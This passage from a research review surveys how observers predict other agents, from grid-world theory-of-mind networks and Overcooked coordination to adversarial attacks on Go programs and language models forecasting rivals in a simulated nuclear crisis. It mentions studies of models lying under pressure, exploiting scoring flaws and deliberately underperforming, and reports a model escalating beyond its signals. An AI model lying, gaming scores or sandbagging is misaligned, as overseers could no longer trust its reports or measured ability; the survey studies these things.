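Here a^τ and â^τ are the first τ actions of each record, z_k is the k-th way of scoring a record against the hypothesis, and w_k is its weight. The algorithm generates further imaginary records, 50 in the main experiments, to estimate how much T varies when the hypothesis is true. It fits a bell curve that can lean to one side to the resulting values of T, and rejects the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real T is less than 1% of its peak.

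Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried this on targets that chose actions at random, with new probabilities at every step. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the test was right at nearly 100% of steps. It did badly when the only score compared how often the target took each action overall, because all these targets took every action about equally often in the long run.

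The test did less well in 78 simple games where the target adapted to the other player. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but rejected wrong ones only some of the time, and changing the scores made no difference. It missed wrong hypotheses because the target's policy might differ from the hypothesis only in how it responded to moves the other player never made. When the researchers made that player move at random, which revealed more of the target's policy, the test caught many more wrong hypotheses. It still missed many when the targets were neural networks, partly because some of the networks behaved almost identically.

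An observer can therefore use the test to discover that its model is wrong, but a model that passes may have been tested in only a few situations. An observer that can only watch also cannot make the random moves that helped.

### Machine Theory of Mind

Both of these methods need someone to supply the hypotheses. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, the ToMnet, on the behaviour of many agents so that it would learn to predict what a new one would do. The agents were placed in 11-by-11 grids with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects, where they could move in four directions or stay put. The network's input included the whole grid and every move, but not the agents' rewards, policies or identities.

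One part of the network turned an agent's past episodes into an embedding of its character. Another summarised what the agent had done so far in the current episode. A third used both to predict the agent's next action, the object it would eventually take and the squares it would visit.

The simplest agents ignored their surroundings and chose each action with a fixed probability. Some kinds were nearly deterministic, while others were erratic. Given between zero and ten single moves by a new agent, the network made predictions close to the ideal Bayesian forecast. After a single move to the left, that forecast gives a 96% chance that a nearly deterministic agent will move left again, compared with 25% for an erratic agent.

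In these experiments, the network's predictions got worse on unfamiliar kinds of agent, because a network trained only on nearly deterministic agents will mistake one random move for a fixed habit. Training on a mixture of nearly deterministic and more random agents taught the network to allow for either, but whoever chose the mixture had to know that both kinds existed.

In the next experiments, each agent had a favourite object and planned the best route to it. One past episode was enough for the network to make sensible predictions about an agent's behaviour on a new grid. Some of the agents had a movement penalty 50 times as high, so they usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, the network predicted that it would seek orange again, but if it had taken a nearby green one, the network predicted that it would next take something nearby,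 whatever the colour.

This seems to separate what an agent wants from its penalty for moving. The network could do this because all the agents in its training planned perfectly. Training on those agents therefore gave it the assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann proved an observer needs.

The hardest targets were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The ToMnet trained on 120 of them and then predicted the behaviour of 120 others. On average (geometric mean, calculated from the reported losses), it assigned a probability of about 48% to the action an agent took, compared with 33% for a version given no information about the individual agent. It also sorted the agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, which followed walls in opposite directions.

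When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the network the embeddings of the wrong agent, the typical probability fell to 13%, below the 20% of a blind guess among five actions. An observer that confuses one agent with another may therefore do worse than one with no model of the individual. All 120 test agents were new individuals of familiar kinds, so the 48% figure does not measure how well the network would predict agents of a new kind.

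The best-known experiment adapts a test from child psychology. An agent sees its favourite object, then walks away to reach another goal and may not see the object change places. When the agent missed the change, the ToMnet, which saw it, correctly predicted that the agent would return to the old spot. It did so even if no objects had moved during its training. The researchers describe this as an implicit grasp of false beliefs. A simpler explanation may be that the network learned that agents do not react at once to distant events. It also did not learn precisely how far each agent could see, and somewhat overestimated the effect of changes out of sight.

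### When an opponent model helps

The ToMnet could observe everything and did not have to act. Later researchers put the observer inside an agent with its own goals, limited what it could see, and measured how much its opponent model improved the agent's performance. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied two agents competing for food on a small grid. Each agent could see only two squares away in thick fog, or five in thin fog, and could not see through walls.

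The researchers' opponent model takes the learner's recent observations as input and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading. To train it, the researchers labelled each stage of past games with the food the opponent went on to reach. The labels came from the true state of the game, which the learner cannot see while playing. The learner used the map to choose its moves, and the researchers compared it with an otherwise similar learner that had no map.

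The researchers tested the learner against three opponents. The greedy one, which the learner had trained against, goes for the nearest food unless it estimates that the learner is closer. The committed one picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. The learner had never played against it, although the opponent model's earlier training had included it. The tracker sees through the fog and races to whatever food is nearest the learner. The table gives the results on a map with seven widely spread pieces of food, where an equal share is 3.5. The last column shows the results when the researchers blanked out the opponent model's map after training.

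| Opponent | Fog | Extra food with the opponent model | Same, with its map blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Committed | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Committed | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Against the greedy opponent, the learner with the opponent model got 95–99.9% of an equal share, and the learner without it got 77–88%. The advantage almost disappeared against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's aim depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. The model also helped little on a map where the food was close together, because losing one piece mattered less when another was nearby.

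These figures come from a training method that looks three steps ahead when it assigns credit for a reward. With a less stable one-step method, the learner without an opponent model sometimes failed to learn properly. In thin fog on the same map, it ended training with only 37–46% of an equal share. In that setting, the opponent model added 1.50 pieces of food against the greedy opponent, and 0.84 of that remained after the researchers blanked out the model's map. Much of the benefit must have come from steadier training rather than from predicting the opponent during play.

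A running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, which is simpler than an opponent model, sometimes helped almost as much. When both learners also had this estimate, the opponent model's advantage against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog (averaged over both training methods).

Each of these results comes from three training runs, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Blanking out the map also gives the learner an input that was absent from its training, which probably accounts for some of the losses in the last column. Still, the results suggest that an opponent model is most useful when the observer can see little, the target's goal is unclear, and a wrong guess has serious consequences.

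### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves. They have no separate opponent model, but the policy they learn suits a partner or rival like themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested what happens when the other player is a person. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it for a shared reward.

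The researchers also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used these games to train a network to predict what a person would do next, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They then used reinforcement learning to train a cook to work with this model of a person. A second model, trained on different games, took the place of people in the first round of tests.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. An agent trained with the stand-in did much better with it, so human clumsiness doesn't fully explain the drop. In one kitchen, the best plan was for the person to fetch an onion while the agent served the soup. An agent that expected the person to follow this plan would go for a plate to serve the soup, even if the person was clearly going for one too.

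With real people, the agent trained on the human model beat the self-play agents in most kitchens, though by smaller margins. Even a poor model of a partner was therefore useful, since the model predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in. An agent that planned its moves in advance did well with an exact model of its partner, but with the approximate model it could get stuck and do much worse. How accurate a model has to be seems to depend on how much the agent relies on the model's predictions being exact.

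Researchers next tried training agents with a wider range of artificial partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, which uses several self-play agents and less skilled copies of them saved earlier in training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that these partners can vary in skill but still share the same preferences. In a kitchen where onion soup was the efficient choice, all the partners made onion soup, and the agent trained with them spoiled the plans of a person who wanted to make tomato soup.

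Another method, CoMeDi, selects partners whose habits clash, so that the agent has to learn several ways of working together. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one kitchen. Only the CoMeDi agent scored higher on average than the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, and the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 people, AI agents generally scored lower with human partners than with other AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in how much the participants had played.

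Most of these agents had trained in the kitchens where they were tested. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partner and the kitchen. They trained a group of partners in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. When trained without this task, it coordinated less well with unfamiliar AI partners.

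In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, this agent scored higher than five earlier agents, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Those four failed almost completely in 100 new kitchens. The agent's internal state also reflected its partner's skill, so it had apparently learned to judge ability from behaviour. But some of the artificial partners were less skilled only because they came from earlier in training, and none had a reason to hide its abilities.

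### Go programs and unfamiliar opponents

Carroll and colleagues suggested why self-play agents had beaten human experts at games such as Go. In a competitive game, an agent can plan for the strongest reply, and any mistake by the opponent helps it. In their small example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when the person errs, but in a cooperative version, the person's error leaves an agent that expects 8 points with 1.

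An experiment with KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play, complicates this argument. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, although human amateurs could easily defeat them. Their main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of their groups, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and expert human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

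*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

The evidence mostly suggests that KataGo lost because it misread the board rather than because it misjudged its opponent. Both players in Go see every stone, and a player who evaluated every position correctly would not need an opponent model. Carroll and colleagues' argument depends on such a player, and KataGo only approximates one. The trick also worked whether a program or a person used it, which suggests that the pattern of stones mattered more than who placed them.

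The way KataGo predicts its opponent's moves probably contributed. Its search concentrates on moves that KataGo itself would consider, and self-play had presumably given it little practice with such rings. A test like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's could have revealed that the opponent did not play like KataGo. But that result would not have shown how KataGo should respond, because most opponents who play strangely are weak.

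The result also shows how an observer could misjudge KataGo. Its record against strong players was excellent, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that no amateur would beat it. The record was accurate, but it contained few positions of the kind that exposed the weakness.

### The limits of small worlds

In a small simulated world, researchers can give an observer the wrong agent's embedding, blank out its predictions or change the kitchen, and measure the effect. Few real settings allow this. Failures in a simulated world are also informative because they cannot be due to missing data or a faulty camera.

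Success in these experiments is hard to interpret because the researchers who train the observer also choose the kinds of agent it meets. The ToMnet did well on new agents of familiar kinds, and Fictitious Co-Play worked well but failed with a partner who wanted tomato soup. Neither result helps estimate how often an observer in ordinary use would meet a kind of agent that the researchers had not thought to include.

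These worlds also make ability unusually easy to judge. Their agents pursue fixed goals as well as they can, so an agent that performs badly is usually weak. An observer trained only on such agents would have no reason to learn that a capable agent might choose to perform badly.

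## Experiments with language models as observers

Language models learn from text about far more kinds of agent than a researcher could build into a grid world, including people who bluff, make mistakes and hide what they can do. They might therefore judge an unfamiliar agent better than a network trained on a few artificial kinds. Language models already rate ability from transcripts, but most of the experiments below test the more basic skill of predicting what another agent will do from what it has done.

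Researchers have often tested this skill with short stories in which a character holds a false belief. A model may answer correctly only because the story resembles others in its training data, and small changes to the story can change the answer. A repeated game is a harder test, because every round brings new evidence and the opponent may be adapting too.

### Hide-and-seek against a known opponent

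In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play matching pennies. In each round, the seeker wins a point and the hider loses one if their actions match, and the reverse happens if they differ. Some opponents followed simple rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. Others were simulated learners, the simplest of which estimated how often the language model chose each action. The more sophisticated learners allowed for the possibility that the language model was learning about them.

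These opponents follow fixed programs and are not perfectly rational, so Foster and Young's theorem does not rule out predicting them. In every round, the researchers could calculate the opponent's true probability of choosing each action and its prediction of the language model's action. They could therefore score a forecast against that probability, which is more informative than a single move.

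Good results in this game do not require good forecasts. If the opponent will choose the first action with probability 0.55, a seeker that forecasts 0.95 makes the same choice as one that forecasts 0.55. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. Against the most sophisticated learner in its training, its average score as seeker over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3. As hider it had averaged −14.4, and training brought this up to −1.2. Another version, which learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move as well, also played better. But its forecasts were typically wrong by 36 percentage points, compared with 23 for always answering 50%. (These typical errors are root-mean-square figures, calculated from the reported squared errors.)

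Training the small model directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked better, as long as the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. With that description, training cut the typical error from 28 points to 10. On a fresh set of games, removing the description raised the error from 11 points to 23. Further training with the description missing from half the examples lowered the error without a description to 18 points, compared with 22 after the same amount of training with the description always present, but forecasts of the simplest learner got worse. The model had mostly learned to predict opponents whose type it was given, and was much worse at working out the type itself.

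The researchers used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, to separate three abilities: following the opponent's rules, inferring the opponent's beliefs from its play, and using those beliefs when someone else supplies them. These beliefs are the opponent's estimates of how likely GPT-5.4 is to choose each action.

| What GPT-5.4 had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculate the opponent's next move from its exact rules | Within 0.001 of the true probability in 96% of 54 rounds |
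| Infer the opponent's belief from play alone | Typical error of 16 points, against 11 for always answering 50% |
| Choose an action using its own estimate of that belief | Best action in 67% of 54 rounds |
| Choose an action using the true belief | Best action in 96% of the same 54 rounds |

GPT-5.4 could therefore carry out the opponent's reasoning but could not reliably reconstruct it from the record. The record contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. Using the same observations, a predictor trained for this game forecast the opponent's next move with a typical error of 14 points, while GPT-5.4's error was 24 or 25 points, depending on whether it also had to state the opponent's belief. The trained predictor had practiced on opponents of this kind, so the comparison shows that better forecasts were possible, but not that a newcomer should have matched them.

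The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because a player in this game who knows what the opponent expects only has to do the opposite, whether hiding or seeking. GPT-5.4 did use the content of the belief, since it chose worse when the researchers supplied beliefs taken from other games. The rows also come from small, separate studies of six to 24 games, with ten rounds per game, so they do not form one matched experiment.

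### From observation to belief to action

Researchers can look inside a language model to find where its judgement of an opponent goes wrong. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a small version of poker, simple two-action games against an opponent with fixed habits, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to hide that they do not know a secret word.

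For each hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the fact from the model's internal activity just before it acts. They also asked the model to state the same fact in words. The probe was more accurate than the model's stated answer in four of the five tests. The exception was guessing the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

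A probe might be doing the inference itself instead of reading the model's conclusion. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the raw record of play. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. But it was no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, so the language model must have done some of the inference about type.

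The models did worse when a judgement required several steps. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the habits of two types of opponent, and the larger models identified the opponent's type correctly more than 75% of the time. When each type had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the models had to deduce each type's habits from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. These versions differ in more than the number of steps, so the extra steps may not explain the whole decline.

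The models also learned less from new evidence as a game went on. In one prompt, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%, so each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 2.25. In early rounds, Llama's internal beliefs shifted by about the right amount. Later they shifted too little, and by round 10 the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. A model like this would probably be slow to notice a target that changed its behaviour late in a long interaction.

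Even when a model's belief was sound, the model often didn't act on it. The researchers calculated that in about 95% of the two-action games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action according to the belief that the probe found. Llama's own play took it 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on the belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. One cause, unrelated to the opponent, was that Llama tended to choose whichever action was labeled "A", even when the prompt listed "B" first.

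Xie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between forecasts and actions in Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the action it named as best followed from its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker. A version trained with rewards for consistency and accurate forecasts gave answers that agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were still less accurate than always answering 50%, so its consistency did not show that it understood the opponent.

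When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the open models' internal beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their choices but did not consistently earn more. Several differences may explain why GPT-5.4 succeeded when it received the opponent's true belief. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, it had correct information, and its game needed only a simple rule, whereas the open models had to combine their own imperfect estimates with payoffs that changed from game to game.

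Newer models seem better at acting on their beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its own stated belief in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Their updates also got worse over a long game, but more slowly. When the opponent is itself learning, as in hide-and-seek, forming an accurate belief may be a more persistent problem than acting on it, because the opponent's habits keep changing.

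One possible remedy is to make the opponent model explicit. In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model explains each of the opponent's moves after the fact, and the system turns these explanations into a diagram of how the opponent decides. It keeps the intermediate steps that come up most often and uses the diagram to predict the next move. Cao and colleagues report that this works better than other ways of structuring a model's reasoning. A frequent step may still be wrong, though, because the same language model proposes all the steps and may tend to repeat the same explanation.

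### Expectations of people

A language model that observes a person already has expectations from its training, and these may be wrong in a consistent direction. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of people's actual choices. The models overestimated how often people chose the option with the highest average payoff.

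The same paper also tested what models infer about people from their choices. The models' inferences closely matched those people make, apparently because people also tend to assume that others are rational. A model can therefore sound as perceptive as a human observer while making the same mistake. For example, if someone turns down a good bet because they misjudged the odds, an observer that assumes rationality will conclude that they dislike risk. This is a milder form of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

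Later results are mixed. Ashokkumar and colleagues concluded in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Those results are averages over many people, so a model could predict them well without being able to predict any one person. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

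### Language models as targets

Many of the agents that an AI system has to judge will be language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a language model's answers are consistent enough for an observer to predict some from others. The observer was a statistical formula rather than another language model. The questions were about whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

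For each of 500 cases in each area, the researchers asked for the target's judgement in 16 ways. Three questions asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decision questions included a threshold, such as "screen the patient if the risk is at least 10%". Others presented the same choice as a bet or specified how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be relative to the other.

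Suppose a model recommends screening when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. If it follows instructions, it must think the risk is somewhere between the two. An observer can then predict that it will accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, but refuse the bet if it wins only four. Smolin and Wilder allow for noise by giving each case a single hidden number z, the target's degree of belief, and assuming that the probability P of answering yes to a given question satisfies

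ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)).

The observer learns α and β for each question from other cases. Together they determine the level of belief at which the target is equally likely to answer yes or no. A larger β means that the target switches more sharply at that level, so β measures consistency, much as it did in the example where a bonus separated careful choosers from erratic ones.

With the most capable targets, the formula could predict decisions from stated probabilities and vice versa. It put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive benefit of all the other answers combined.

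The formula also worked on questions and subjects it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of describing a decision and tested it on the third, did the same with three subject areas, and then held out one of each at once. For the most capable targets, the formula still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60–80% of the variation, but its predictions for weaker models got much worse.

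Stronger models are easier to predict because they behave more as if they form one estimate and then apply the stated rule. GPT-5.6 Terra switched its answer close to the threshold in its instructions, however the researchers described the choice. Weaker models also tended to say yes more often as the probability they assigned rose, but the relationship was loose and the wording shifted their answers. They often needed a higher probability to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent decision about screening. An observer has to learn these quirks separately for each wording, so what it learns from one helps less with another.

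Two runs of the same model can also reach different beliefs. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. An observer who has watched one run should therefore be less confident about another.

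These results depend on conditions that an observer often lacks. The researchers asked the target 16 questions about every case, which is a test rather than observation alone. The prompts also supplied the payoffs, so the observer did not have to work out what the target wanted. The target had no reason to mislead anyone. The results concern how well the target's answers fit together, and those answers could still be wrong.

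### Other models as a guide

An observer could also predict a target's behaviour from that of similar agents. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared this with asking the target about itself. They studied 12 model configurations from six companies on nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a scoring system and giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. Each test had many conditions. In the test of giving in, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model gave in.

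The table shows how well different sources predicted which conditions would produce more of the behaviour. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The target's predictions about AI systems in general, given the questions | 0.28 |
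| Claude Sonnet 4, given the target's record in other conditions | 0.28 |
| The target's predictions about itself, given the questions | 0.24 |
| The target's predictions about itself, given its own record | 0.19 |
| The target's behaviour in newly written, similar situations | 0.14 |
| The target's predictions about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |

The behaviour of other models was by far the best guide to the target's behaviour, and the target's unaided account of itself was almost useless. Given the same record of the target's behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions than the target did, so the target seems to have had no useful private knowledge of its own habits. The target's self-reports were also too favourable. On tests of harmful behaviour, it predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI systems in general. The newest models in the study showed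 no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the data could not rule out a small one.

This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities were very informative, because the two studies asked different questions. Smolin and Wilder asked the target about a patient or a game and then predicted its decision about the same case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked the target how often it would behave in a certain way across many situations. A model can report a judgement it has just made without having any record of its general tendencies.

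The average behaviour of other models predicts a target's behaviour only where models resemble one another. The correlation was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in scoring and 0.83 for accuracy on academic questions, since a subject that is hard for one model is usually hard for the rest. For policy violations by AI agents, it was −0.09. The average also cannot show how a particular target differs from other models, which is often what the observer needs to know. The dispatcher could reasonably start with the results of similar programs on hard jobs, which are probably a better guide than the program's own promises, but those results would not show whether this program was an exception.

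The low figure for newly written situations comes from scenarios that Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write to resemble those in each test. The target's behaviour in these scenarios was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original test, except in one set about AI agents turning against their employers (0.56). The result is a warning for anyone who relies on observation, because two situations can look alike to the person or program comparing them and still lead the target to behave differently.

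### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Payne's simulation had language models forecast one another while each tried to win. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, a model first reflected on the situation and its rival's intentions, then forecast the rival's next action, and finally decided on a public signal of what it would do and a private action that could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time.

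The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and a threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also underestimated aggression by an average of 43 points.

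Payne considers the models generally accurate, and their written descriptions of one another were often perceptive. Their average errors are harder to interpret, because a crude rule such as "it will do what it did last turn" might also have a small average error against a steady rival. An average can also hide a few very large errors, which could decide the outcome in this game.

The worst errors came when a deadline changed how a rival behaved. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of those wins, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude had read GPT-5.2's earlier behavior correctly, but that behavior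 came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait.

Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. GPT-5.2 had just signalled a major escalation and then done very little, and Gemini predicted that it would stop short of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, scored at 725. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one, and this turned the campaign into all-out war. In a second case, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", but an accident again produced all-out war. Gemini's forecast was therefore closer to what GPT-5.2 intended than to what happened.

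The simulation is better evidence that language models can misjudge a rival than of how often they would. It covered only three models and 21 games, too few to show how language models in general would forecast a rival. The evidence about deadlines is weaker, because GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models. Each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that other details of the scenarios may explain some of the difference. The 329 turns of play are not independent tests, since one misjudgement can affect the rest of a game. No people took part, and models may treat an invented war differently from a real one.

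The models also misjudged the reasons for behaviour they had observed accurately. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved it often went further than it had announced. Its private reasoning gave strategic grounds for escalating, but GPT-5.2 could not see that reasoning and concluded that Claude either failed to anticipate how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto its rival.

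On its own, the record shows a gap between Claude's words and actions, but not whether Claude intended it. The right response might depend on whether it did. A rival that has lost control of its own escalation may welcome a way out, but one that deliberately escalates further than it signals may take the same offer as proof that the tactic works.

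## Estimating how able an agent is from its observed work

The experiments with language models mostly tested whether an observer could predict a target's next action. An estimate of ability must also cover tasks harder than any the observer has seen the target attempt. Examiners face this problem when they use a few dozen answers to judge what a student could do on other questions. Their standard tool is *item response theory*, which assigns an ability to each respondent and a difficulty to each question. AI researchers now use it to compare language models.

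### Ability and difficulty

In the simplest version, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to language models that mark students' answers, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

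Suppose two agents, with abilities θ = 0 and θ = 3, each attempt 50 easy tasks of difficulty b = −4. The weaker agent gets each task right 98.2% of the time, so it has a 0.40 probability of getting all 50 right, compared with 0.96 for the abler agent. A perfect score is therefore only 2.4 times as likely to come from the abler agent. On a task with b = 2, their chances of success are 12% and 73%. A single success on that task is 6.1 times as likely to come from the abler agent, which is about as much evidence as 105 easy successes in a row.

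An agent with θ = 10 would be even more likely, though only slightly, to get all 50 easy tasks right. An observer that concludes the target is probably not that able is relying on prior beliefs about which abilities are common.

Fuller versions of the theory add two numbers for each task. The first, *discrimination*, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model without it could not fit the dispatcher's invented figures, in which the log odds of success for strong and weak programs differ by 1.65 on easy jobs and by 3.35 on hard ones, so discrimination is about twice as high for the hard jobs. The second number is a minimum chance of success, which allows for lucky guesses. If the task with b = 2 were a multiple-choice question with four options, the two agents' chances would be 34% and 80%, and a success would favour the abler one by only 2.4 to 1.

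Researchers usually estimate the difficulty of test items together with the agents' abilities, from a table of which agents got which items right. Human tests draw on very large samples of people, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers may have only tens or hundreds of distinct language models, which can make the estimated difficulties much less precise.

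The estimate may also measure a different ability from the one the observer had in mind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that abilities extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for a model's size. Kearns's alternative uses size to help estimate several abilities and treats each score as an imperfect measurement of them. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that did not allow for measurement error. In every version, θ describes performance, which may differ from capability.

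### What correct solutions reveal

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to 100% that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The researchers tested whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how well it would do on hard ones.

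The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. The targets were 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. For each group, the observer could use seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year, whose abilities it knew. The tasks covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it at the first attempt. The researchers set the other tasks aside as hard and used item response theory to measure each target's ability on them. The observer saw only correct solutions, to at most 100 easy tasks in each subject, so it could not learn from wrong final answers.

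The most successful method was *pairwise judging*. A language model, chosen from the three strongest reference models, read a task with two correct solutions and had to pick the one from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever solution came first.

The judge also compared the reference models with one another, so the researchers could work out how its choices related to known differences in ability. Suppose it picks the more able of two reference models 62% of the time when they are one unit apart. If it then prefers a target to a reference model 73% of the time, the target is about two units more able, because the log odds are twice as large. The final estimate is a weighted average of such comparisons, shifted somewhat towards the average ability of the reference models.

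The other methods used a judge's rating of each solution on its own, an embedding of each solution, or counts of simple features such as length and expressions of doubt. The baseline estimate for every target was the average ability of the reference models, because perfect scores on easy tasks do not distinguish one target from another.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
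| Rating one solution at a time | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 |
| Simple features | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

A squared error of 0.26 means the estimates were typically off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. If a target had a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, an observer who overestimated its ability by half a unit would forecast 62%, and one who overestimated it by 1.2 units would forecast 77%. Across all four subjects combined, only pairwise judging beat the baseline on a test that also penalised overconfidence. Within individual subjects, its advantage was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity.

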